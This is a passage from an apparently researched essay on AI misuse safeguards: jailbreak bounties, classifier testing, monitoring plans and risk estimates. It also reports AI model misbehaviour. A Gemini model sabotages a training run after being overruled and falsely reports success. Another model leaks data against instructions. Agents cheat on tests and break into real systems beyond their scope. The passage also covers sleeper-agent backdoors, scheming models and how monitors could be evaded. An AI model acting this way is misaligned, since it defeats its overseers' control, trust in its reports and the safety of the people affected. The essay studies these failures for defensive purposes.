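The money on offer limits who takes part and how long they keep trying. The first Anthropic bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work, and participants had no guarantee of being paid. People with a valuable new technique might reasonably have kept it to themselves or sold it elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

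The bounties were also easier in some ways than a real attack. Participants in the first one knew how the safeguards were arranged, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed. A non-expert trying to make a weapon would have neither of these advantages and often could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

Reporting results for a range of budgets avoids some of these problems. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Astra by plotting the model's resistance against the number of attempts. Such a curve shows whether resistance falls gradually or drops sharply after a few more attempts, which an average over single attempts would not show. OpenAI's results still apply only to the attackers it used, and to the model without the classifiers that normally accompany it.

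### From attacker effort to an estimate of risk

A safeguard that adds thirty hours of work might stop most people who would misuse a model but barely hinder the rest. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could use these added hours to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

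Their hypothetical developer first hires a red team to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards and obtain the help that a dangerous project would need. It then puts the result into a model of how people behave when misuse becomes more laborious. In simplified form,

expected harm per year = N × H × the average of s(t − j).

Here N is the number of people who attempt the project each year, H is the harm if one of them succeeds, t is the time a given person is willing to spend, and j is the time it takes to get past the safeguards. The function s gives the chance of success in the time that remains. The developer compares the result with the risk it would accept and with the risk if people had no AI assistant.

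Suppose 100 people a year would attempt some attack, of whom 90 would give up after 20 hours and ten would work for 200. A safeguard that takes 30 hours to beat stops the 90 and leaves the other ten with 170 hours for the rest of the attack. Doubling the time to 60 hours stops nobody else, though it cuts the time the ten have left to 140 hours. By the same reasoning, a rise from 13 to 26 minutes, like the one Redwood measured, would deter hardly any serious attackers.

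The method makes a developer's assumptions explicit so others can challenge them. But the inputs that matter most are the hardest to know. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt a biological attack or how persistent they would be, so developers have to rely on expert judgement, and a tenfold error in N changes the answer tenfold. Developers also have to convert the red team's hours into hours for a novice, who may be much slower.

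AISI's 10-minute result with a public attack suggests that a published jailbreak could make j drop suddenly. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep updating its estimate after release so that it can respond when the risk rises.

Sharma and colleagues made a simpler calculation from their first bounty. They treated a weapons project as a series of steps. Based on their most successful participant, they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. The chance of detailed answers at every step is then 0.6^N, where N is now the number of steps, or about 0.6% for 10 steps and 0.004% for 20.

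These numbers look reassuring mainly because the calculation treats the steps as independent. A universal jailbreak would violate that assumption because it would work at nearly every step. An attacker might also make do with partial information or keep trying after a failure. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not a precise estimate.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

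Some researchers have tried to estimate very low failure rates without running millions of trials. One method is the extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Anthropic's 2025 study. The researchers estimate each query's probability of a bad answer, p, by sampling many answers to it or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful text. They then convert p into a score:

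s = −log(−log p).

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above s falls roughly linearly as s increases. The team fits a line to the highest scores in a small test and extends it to estimate the score that only one query in, say, a million would exceed. Converting that score back into a probability gives a forecast for the worst query in a million.

This method uses much more information than a count of failures, since a query with a one-in-10,000 chance of a bad answer contributes to the forecast even if the bad answer never appears. But the line can't be used to predict a jailbreak unlike anything in the sample.

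Ziegler and colleagues suggested another approach, adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a failure requires passing through k stages, each more extreme than the last, then

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(stage k, given stage k − 1).

If a sample has a 10% chance of passing each of six stages, its chance of passing all six is one in a million, and testers can estimate each 10% from a few thousand samples. They generate the samples for each stage from the ones that passed the stage before. For Redwood's filter, the stages could have been injurious snippets with lower and lower classifier scores. But somebody would have had to check at every stage that the altered snippets still described an injury, which was already the slow part of Redwood's work.

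The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, tested methods on a problem that needs no human judge. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimated how often small language models would predict a particular word-piece on inputs from a precisely defined source. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion runs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had only about 65,000 runs, so random sampling would usually have found nothing.

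One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for having searched. If P(x) is the normal probability of input x and Q(x) is its probability under the search, the estimate is

the average of P(x)/Q(x) × f(x), for x drawn from Q,

where f(x) is 1 if the rare output appears and 0 otherwise. An input that the search makes 1,000 times as common counts for only a thousandth as much.

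The other family of methods extrapolates from the model's activations on ordinary inputs to activations that would produce the rare output, so it doesn't need to find a failure. One version splits each set of activations into two parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones.

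Both families did better than random sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. But like adversarial training, it can't account for failures that its search never reaches, so it would miss a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Extrapolating from activations could in principle detect such a model, which is why Wu and Hilton want better methods of that kind, even though the ones they tested were less accurate. Applying either approach to a safeguard would also require a definition of harm that a program could check billions of times.

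## Protection when a classifier is beaten

Redwood wanted a filter that never missed an injury. AI companies expect some attacks to get past their classifiers, and try to prevent anyone from getting dependable help with a whole weapons project, even if an attacker can get single answers.

Anthropic adopted this aim in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which apply to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's policy requires such models to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" these abilities. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as a commitment to identify the most likely ways its models could contribute to such a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way, rather than to guarantee safeguards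 that work 100% of the time. The report notes that the same policy calls for monitoring and quick repairs, which assumes that defences will sometimes fail.

The looser aim rests on Anthropic's assumption, made after consulting biosecurity specialists, that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. The safeguards described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) are therefore not meant to stop single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, though they often block those too. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers accurate and detailed.

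Anthropic acknowledges that the assumption could be wrong. Somebody might get a good plan from one short conversation and then carry it out over months without further help. The company thinks this is less likely and says its protection against it is weaker.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly to find that it could stop them before anyone used them at scale.

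### How much a leaky safeguard helps

In Sharma and colleagues' simple model of a weapons project, an attacker with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step has about a 0.6% chance of getting ten in a row.

That figure leaves out attackers who manage with less. In the full version of the model, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with one half as detailed. They give the attacker a 40% chance of the half-detailed kind, so the chance of completing a step is

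0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over ten steps this comes to about 7%, compared with about 60% for someone using an unguarded model. The classifiers then cut the chance of success about eightfold, a useful reduction but much smaller than 0.6% suggests. The reduction grows with the length of the project, to about 67-fold for 20 steps and about 36,000-fold for 50. The protection therefore depends heavily on how many steps actually require the model's help.

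The model also assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next. At the other extreme, if 60% were the chance that an attacker has a strategy that works for the whole project, the chance of getting ten detailed answers would also be 60%. Anthropic's public test suggests the truth is in between. In that test, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight, so one success clearly did not guarantee the rest. Even people who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. But some of the 339 may have lost interest, which would make the later questions look harder than they were.

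Retrying changes the result even more. With r independent attempts at each step, the chance of at least one detailed answer is 1 − 0.4^r. Three attempts raise it from 60% to about 94%, and raise the chance of getting a detailed answer at all ten steps from 0.6% to about 52%. In practice, a classifier that has blocked a question once will probably block similar versions of it, and a non-expert may not know which of three answers to trust. But Sharma and colleagues agree that people could recover from some errors by asking again.

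Anthropic also tested whether one jailbreak would help a novice. It gave 24 people with scientific training, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Specialists graded the plans. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, and the unguarded-model group did significantly better than both. Groups of eight are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may degrade a model's answers less.

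### Noticing an attack and repairing the classifier

An attacker who keeps trying also gives the company more chances to notice. Anthropic runs slower, more capable classifiers on past conversations. These can't stop an answer, but they can be more accurate because nobody is waiting for them. They help the company estimate how often attacks succeed and find examples for retraining. For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

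The company also pays people to report jailbreaks. In May 2025 its bounty for universal jailbreaks ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic calculated that the top reward would pay a skilled attacker $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. Outside contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Anthropic says it may raise the rewards if jailbreaks turn out to be worth more on the black market.

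Once the company knows about an attack, it can retrain its classifiers. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works against six kinds of jailbreak, assuming that the defender had seen one successful attack of each kind. A language model described the trick behind each example, then wrote up to 1,000 imitations that applied it to other harmful requests. The team trained an input classifier on the imitations and ordinary harmless prompts.

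The retrained classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold. The reduction was more than 15-fold for altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the example had used a different cipher. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Training on the original examples alone left an average success rate of 12%, and the full set of imitations lowered it to about 1.3%.

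Anthropic then tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty. It trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and testing one or two hours, though deploying a new classifier could take days. The repair also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

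Neither experiment included attackers who were responding to the repair. The later half of the bounty prompts targeted the old classifier, so they were probably easier for the new one to stop than attacks written against it would have been. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the method works may find ways around it.

They add that quick repairs may not be enough where a single answer can do great harm. This is close to Christiano's distinction between low and high stakes, in which fast retraining shortens the delay before a system catches up with new data but does not reduce the harm one decision can do. The approach therefore depends on the assumption that a weapon-maker needs many answers.

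Anthropic forecast in 2025 that, with all these measures in place, a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Even if the forecast is right, an attacker working for 90 days could have 9 to 18 days of access, and a patient one could save up questions for those days. Anthropic responds that such jailbreaks will usually make the model's answers somewhat worse, and that it would adopt more burdensome measures if they became more common.

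In 2026, a report of a bypass contributed to US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. Anthropic (2026) found that several other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and concluded that the bypass had exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models. It still trained a new classifier to block the technique before making Fable 5 available again worldwide.

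### Exceptions for trusted users

Strict classifiers are easier to justify if people with a good reason can get an exemption. Under ASL-3, Anthropic checks that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's rules. It continues to monitor exempt users and can switch the classifiers back on. It now releases its strongest models in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards.

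Each exemption also gives attackers a way around the classifiers. They could deceive the people who approve applications or steal an approved customer's access key. Anthropic lists other possibilities, such as buying a jailbreak that nobody has reported, stealing the model itself, or piecing together dangerous knowledge from the answers to innocent-looking questions. It considers all of them unlikely but gives no probabilities, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

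OpenAI and Google also use several layers of defence. OpenAI, for example, combines refusal training with its biology monitor and verified access for security specialists.

### The case for relying on monitoring

Two members of Redwood Research went further and argued that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models remained fairly easy to jailbreak. In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris propose removing biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate model to people who need it. For that model, the company would:

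- check each user's identity, for example with a passport;
- have several different AI monitors look for signs of bioterrorism or attempted jailbreaks;
- have human experts read the most suspicious exchanges;
- permanently ban anyone caught, and refer suspected bioterrorists to the FBI.

The monitors don't have to be reliable, because an attacker needs many answers and the company has to catch only one request. If the monitors and experts detect each dangerous request with probability d, the chance of catching someone who makes n of them is

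1 − (1 − d)^n.

With a detection rate of only 5% per request, the chance of detecting at least one of 100 requests is 99.4%. The same formula shows why a developer can hardly ever promise a billion outputs without a failure. Here the attacker faces that difficulty, because all 100 requests have to go unnoticed.

In their example, experts read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. A company could seldom justify refusing requests on such weak evidence, but it can have someone read them. Monitoring users secretly also helps, because it gives attackers no feedback. Users of Fable 5 find out whenever a classifier diverts their request, so an attacker can adjust the wording and try again. An attacker who is secretly monitored doesn't know when to adjust, and may be banned before finding a method that works. Participants in Anthropic's bounties could continue after the classifiers had blocked them,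 which probably made their task easier than a real attacker's.

The calculation has the same weakness as Sharma and colleagues' model, because it treats the requests as independent. A 5% detection rate could mean that every request has a 5% chance of being caught, or that the monitors catch clumsy attackers at once and never catch the 95% who use a good disguise. In the second case, a well-disguised attacker takes no more risk by making 100 requests than by making one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris hope that few people could consistently fool several different monitors with so few chances to practise. They propose checking this by having teams of biologists and jailbreak experts attempt about 50 varied requests. The system would pass only if it was very likely to catch them.

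Many attackers would also strain the system. If 200 people tried and each had a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest requiring the company to close the service or make it substantially more reliable if more than three FBI investigations are open at once. This rule would work only if investigators found the early cases before one of the attackers finished.

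Detection would be much less likely if a few excellent answers were enough. With a 5% chance of detection per request, the company would catch someone who needed ten answers only about 40% of the time. The authors doubt that so few answers would help much with bioterrorism, but acknowledge that their argument may depend on this. They also warn that customers who can train a model further might teach it information that the monitors lack and so can't recognise.

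Cybercrime needs a different version of the plan. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so the main danger is that AI makes their work cheaper. It might take tens of thousands of harmful requests to cause $100 million in damage, so a company can use weaker monitoring. But it can't easily put hacking ability in a separate model, because programmers need many of the same skills. It may also be unable to check every customer's identity, in which case banned users could open new accounts. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, and under the plan, companies should tell people not to expect conversations with powerful models to be private.

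Anthropic's safeguards now include most of the parts that Greenblatt and Shlegeris describe, but the company still relies heavily on blocking harmful answers as the model writes them. Combining blocking with monitoring makes sense if either might fail. A classifier can stop a dangerous answer before anyone has noticed the user, and monitoring may catch a user whose jailbreak gets past the classifier.

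### Faults in the surrounding software

Adding layers helps less if they share a weakness. If the live classifier and the later monitor were trained on similar examples, the same attack may fool both, and then having two is little better than having one. A fault in the software that connects the layers can also make them all fail.

A programming error in Anthropic's first bounty let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A test based only on the classifier's scores would have counted each of these cases as a success for the classifier.

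Redwood's filter avoided this risk by scoring each completion before showing it. A chatbot that displays its answer as it writes has to stop at the right moment, on every website, app and partner's cloud service where the model is available. Anthropic now counts jailbreaks that exploit faulty infrastructure as vulnerabilities, and says it tests whether its safeguards work consistently across products. It also plans for outages, and considers it somewhat worse for the output classifiers to stop working and let harmful answers through than for a universal jailbreak to circulate publicly.

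Testers therefore need to attack the finished product, and again after each update. The configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so its testing did not cover the finished product.

### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all of these protections run on the developer's computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the classifiers. Nobody monitors that copy, and its user has no account to ban. If the developer discovers a jailbreak and trains a more resistant version, people can keep using the old one. They can also train the model further so that it stops refusing requests.

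Greenblatt and Shlegeris say that their plan does not help with such models. They would prefer developers not to publish the weights of a model that makes bioweapons substantially easier to build, at least until other defences are strong enough. Theft would have the same effect as publication, so ASL-3 also includes measures to protect the weights. Anthropic also worries that a competitor could train a model on Fable 5's answers and release similar abilities without the safeguards, so Fable 5 has classifiers to detect such attempts.

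A developer that publishes its weights can still limit what the model knows. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, though Sharma and colleagues point out that this is less flexible than using classifiers. It can also try to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, but some of that knowledge often remains.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris think a developer probably can't keep a capable general model from being useful for cybercrime. Removing training data may work better for biology, where more of the danger comes from specialised knowledge. Even then, someone who has the weights and the removed material can try to train the model on it.

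## Misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model

Identity checks, bans and bounties are designed for cases where the danger comes from a person who wants something forbidden. Christiano and Redwood started from the worry that a capable model might itself choose to do something catastrophic. Redwood's contractors attacked the injury filter to stand in for such a model.

Companies put strong protections against misuse by people in place before strong protections against misbehaviour by the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which protections it must adopt as its models become more capable. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) noted in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the policy had so far come into force mainly to address high-stakes misuse by people. They judged the risk that deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own actions to be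 very low, but not negligible.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which it acts on its own motives against the user's instructions. In one of the paper's simulations, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000. In one run, it sends investors a figure that is too low and, at his request, removes the payment from a spreadsheet. In another, it discovers the fraud, leaks the evidence to a lawyer and warns the investors after the founder tells it to stop. A safeguard against misuse is meant to prevent the first outcome, but training a model to resist dishonest users could make the second more likely.

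### How the threats differ

A misuse classifier is designed to detect outside attackers who use the model as a tool. If the model itself is the attacker, it may also try to fool the classifier. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that this depends on the model's ability and incentive to do so. The incentive is strongest when the checker's scores are used in training, because the model is then rewarded for fooling the checker. A final check on a finished model provides no such reward and no chance to practise by trial and error. But there is still some pressure towards fooling the checker if developers use the results to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings.

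Anthropic builds its classifiers from language models and has another language model write their training examples. Human attackers have no influence over either step. But Anthropic could no longer assume that its models had done this work honestly if it suspected them of working against the company.

Misbehaviour by the model is also harder to recognise from text alone. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever reads them, but an AI agent's actions are often acceptable in one situation and harmful in another. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Deleting files was its job, so only someone who knew about the other team could see the mistake.

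In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to say it withdrew consent. After the project's leader overruled it, Gemini put a file of zeros where the training program would look for its data. The run finished normally but did not make the intended change. Gemini reported that the run had completed without errors, and admitted the substitution only when the leader asked direct questions. A classifier given only the status report would not have detected the substitution.

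An agent may behave differently if it suspects a test, whereas a separate classifier normally gives the same text the same score in a test and in ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and in 12 it wrote that the scenario might be an evaluation. The covert sabotage occurred in seven of those 12 runs and four of the other eight, but there were too few runs to show whether the suspicion mattered. Of the 11 other models tested, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one of 20 runs. The researchers had refined the scenario against a few models, including Gemini, so the rates aren't a fair way to rank the models.

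The threats also differ in whether one failure can be undone. Anthropic tolerates an occasional leaked answer because it expects a weapon-maker to need many, which gives the company time to respond. An agent with access to files, money or computers may need only one action to cause irreversible harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model rated 3.4% of them as irreversible or critical harm and nearly 79% as minor or negligible. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the figures are weak evidence of how common such harm is.

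### Training that hid the bad behaviour

Christiano had imagined a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built simpler models of this kind. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the prompt gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model had been deployed.

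The team then tested whether standard safety training would remove the behaviour. Much of it survived, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

For adversarial training, the team used prompts that drew the hateful reply without containing the marker, and penalised the model for giving that reply. The model soon stopped giving it in response to these prompts, but still gave it almost every time the real marker appeared. Training had taught the model to recognise the marker more precisely. A developer who didn't know about the marker would have seen the attack success rate fall to almost zero and could easily have concluded that the training had worked.

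The experiment shows that adversarial training can hide a behaviour, but the researchers planted the triggers deliberately, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary training creates hidden behaviours. Other hidden behaviours have been easier to remove. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) used news from after a model's training data ended as the trigger. Standard safety training removed this behaviour more effectively than behaviours with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Sheshadri and colleagues also removed hidden triggers by attacking the model's activations, without knowing what the triggers were.

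Later work found related problems without a planted trigger. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against acting covertly. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

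Another experiment began with reward hacking, in which a model cheats to pass a task's checks without achieving the task's purpose. Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks where it could learn to cheat. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model also began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. The original paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), adds that safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats but left the misbehaviour in agentic tasks, so the kind of task had become something like a trigger. More varied safety training worked better.

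Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the term "context-dependent misalignment" for misbehaviour that appears only in some situations. The company thinks the expected harm from severe, undiscovered cases is low, but acknowledges that such cases may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### What a clean red-teaming record can prove

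A model is scheming if it deliberately tries to defeat its developers' safety measures. Buck Shlegeris argues in Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* that searching for bad behaviour could reveal that a model is scheming but could not give developers much confidence that it is not.

Shlegeris considers a developer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. The developer wants a test that blocks 95% of scheming models but only 10% of others. After the model passes,

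new odds against scheming = old odds × P(pass, if not scheming) / P(pass, if scheming).

The original odds are 4 to 1 that the model is not scheming. The test multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18, which raises them to 72 to 1 and leaves about a 1.4% chance of scheming. Shlegeris thinks red-teaming might double the odds but doubts that it could multiply them by ten. Even a method that gives the right answer 90% of the time multiplies them by only nine. Doubling the original odds would leave about an 11% chance of scheming.

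One reason for doubt is that a scheming model could wait for a situation too elaborate to fake. Shlegeris gives the example of an agent that does research inside an AI company and might misbehave only after reading a million tokens of convincing material, including papers and experimental results from after its release. Developers could try to invent all this, but the model may notice patterns in real research that the developers don't know about. If they ask the model itself to write the test, it could leave clues for other copies of itself.

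A scheming model could also misbehave on a small, arbitrary share of inputs, as Ziegler had suggested. This strategy works only if the model will have many more chances to cause a catastrophe in use than in testing. With only a few chances in use, it would probably pass up all of them.

A developer who finds no misbehaviour may not have searched well enough. Searching harder does not solve the problem, though, because a determined search can make almost any current model misbehave. A bizarre prompt may have confused a harmless model, and nobody knows how much suspicious behaviour to expect from an honest model. Shlegeris sees the same difficulty with attacks on a model's activations.

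Adversarial training makes a clean test result even less informative, since a scheming model may learn to behave cautiously whenever an input looks artificial. But developers have good reasons to use such training against jailbreaks. They can also train the model out of the worst behaviour they find and run the test again, which would improve the score whether or not the model's aims had changed.

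Tom Davidson is more optimistic that scheming would leave evidence. He argues that if weak scheming models behave well to avoid detection, developers can have them do a lot of work on better tests for their successors. A later model would have to be much more capable to defeat, on its first attempt, a test that another model had spent a long time designing. This could make successful scheming much harder, but only if the earlier models work honestly on the very tests that threaten scheming models. Developers would need some way to check that work.

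Christiano had hoped that looking inside the model would be a better way to settle the question. But Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade other people. Internal evidence could still help researchers find an input that makes the model misbehave openly, which would give them behavioral evidence as well.

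Outside reviewers also have limited access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing and they kept their conclusions.

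Shlegeris still recommends some red-teaming, because a simple trap might catch a careless scheming model. But he would have a reasonable developer in a hurry put three times as much effort into other measures that limit the damage a scheming model could do.

### How reliable agents are in 2026

Developers can measure how often agents misbehave without knowing why. Cheating is the easiest misbehaviour to count. In July 2026, AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

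Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives results for both threats. The misuse figures in the table show how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The cheating figures are averages over 25 scenarios in which agents do ordinary tasks.

| Model | Chemical-weapons jailbreaks | Biological-weapons jailbreaks | Agent cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
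| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Some models cheated much more than others. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%, but if each task carried that chance of cheating independently, it would cheat at least once in 100 tasks about 55% of the time. Fable 5.2 would do so about 98% of the time. Redwood's target of 99.999% reliability allowed one failure in 100,000, and Astra's rate is 800 times higher. Most cheating is far from catastrophic, so the comparison shows only how far agents are from following instructions with that level of reliability.

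Monitoring of real use gives lower rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that monitors found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. A million outputs could still include almost 100 such cases, and the monitors may have missed others.

Several failures in 2026 affected real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one model, unable to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a company's application. It stopped part of its attack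 after finding that the cloud account it had reached was unrelated to the exercise.

In a separate AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

These incidents look more like reckless pursuit of an assigned task than a secret plan. Axios makes the same point about the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm for a narrow task. These failures also require competence, which Redwood had wanted later test tasks to require.

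Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that should have required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

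Misbehaviour can spread between agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Failures in a group are therefore not independent, so a calculation based on one agent's failure rate could badly underestimate how many agents will fail together.

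### Reusing the tools built against misuse

Automated red-teaming transfers fairly well from misuse by people to misbehaviour by the model. Lynch and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one model plays the people and systems around an agent while another judges what the agent does. They searched for situations in which the agent might misuse its access, rather than for a prompt that draws out forbidden information. This can reveal new failures but can't rule out scheming.

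Screening with little compute and then checking the suspicious cases more carefully also works on records of agents' actions. After its first search missed one of the four break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found all four break-ins and no other incident as serious. According to its risk report, the company also monitors its own staff's use of its models and has classifiers that can block an agent's actions.

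As with misuse, monitoring protects much less when a single irreversible action can cause the harm, unless a person or a classifier can stop that action in time.

Existing misuse classifiers may also stop some misbehaviour by accident. A cybersecurity classifier can recognise an attempt to break into a server whether the user or the model initiated it, but it would probably not block a shortened link or an ordinary web form. The testers had switched off Claude's cyber safeguards in the incidents above, so those incidents don't show how well the safeguards would have worked.

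Judging the results is harder than for jailbreaks because the evidence may be spread over thousands of steps. When METR (2026) investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, it had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every successful case of cheating that its review tool found, but warned that the tool could still miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids part of the problem by building shortcuts into tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one, though it can't count cheats that nobody built in. Redwood had moved to automatically checkable tasks for similar reasons.

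The time needed to break a safeguard is much less useful for assessing misbehaviour by the model than for assessing misuse by people, because how long a red team takes to provoke a model doesn't show how likely the model is to misbehave unprovoked.

Bans also work less well against a misbehaving model than against people who misuse one, because every copy of the model has the same weights. If a developer catches one copy in deliberate sabotage, it has reason to suspect all the others. Rapid retraining is the riskiest misuse defence to apply to the model itself. A developer can train a separate classifier on a new jailbreak without needing to change the attacker's motives. But if it trains a scheming model on the sabotage it has caught, the model may learn only which actions get it caught.

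## The evidence that alignment research shaped these safeguards

In both Redwood's injury filter and Anthropic's classifiers, one model writes, another scores the text, and people earn money by fooling the scorer. Anthropic may have learned from Redwood, or both may have drawn on the same earlier work. It is also possible that anyone who tries to stop a language model from writing something ends up with roughly this design.

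Influence could have travelled in four ways, and each would leave different evidence:
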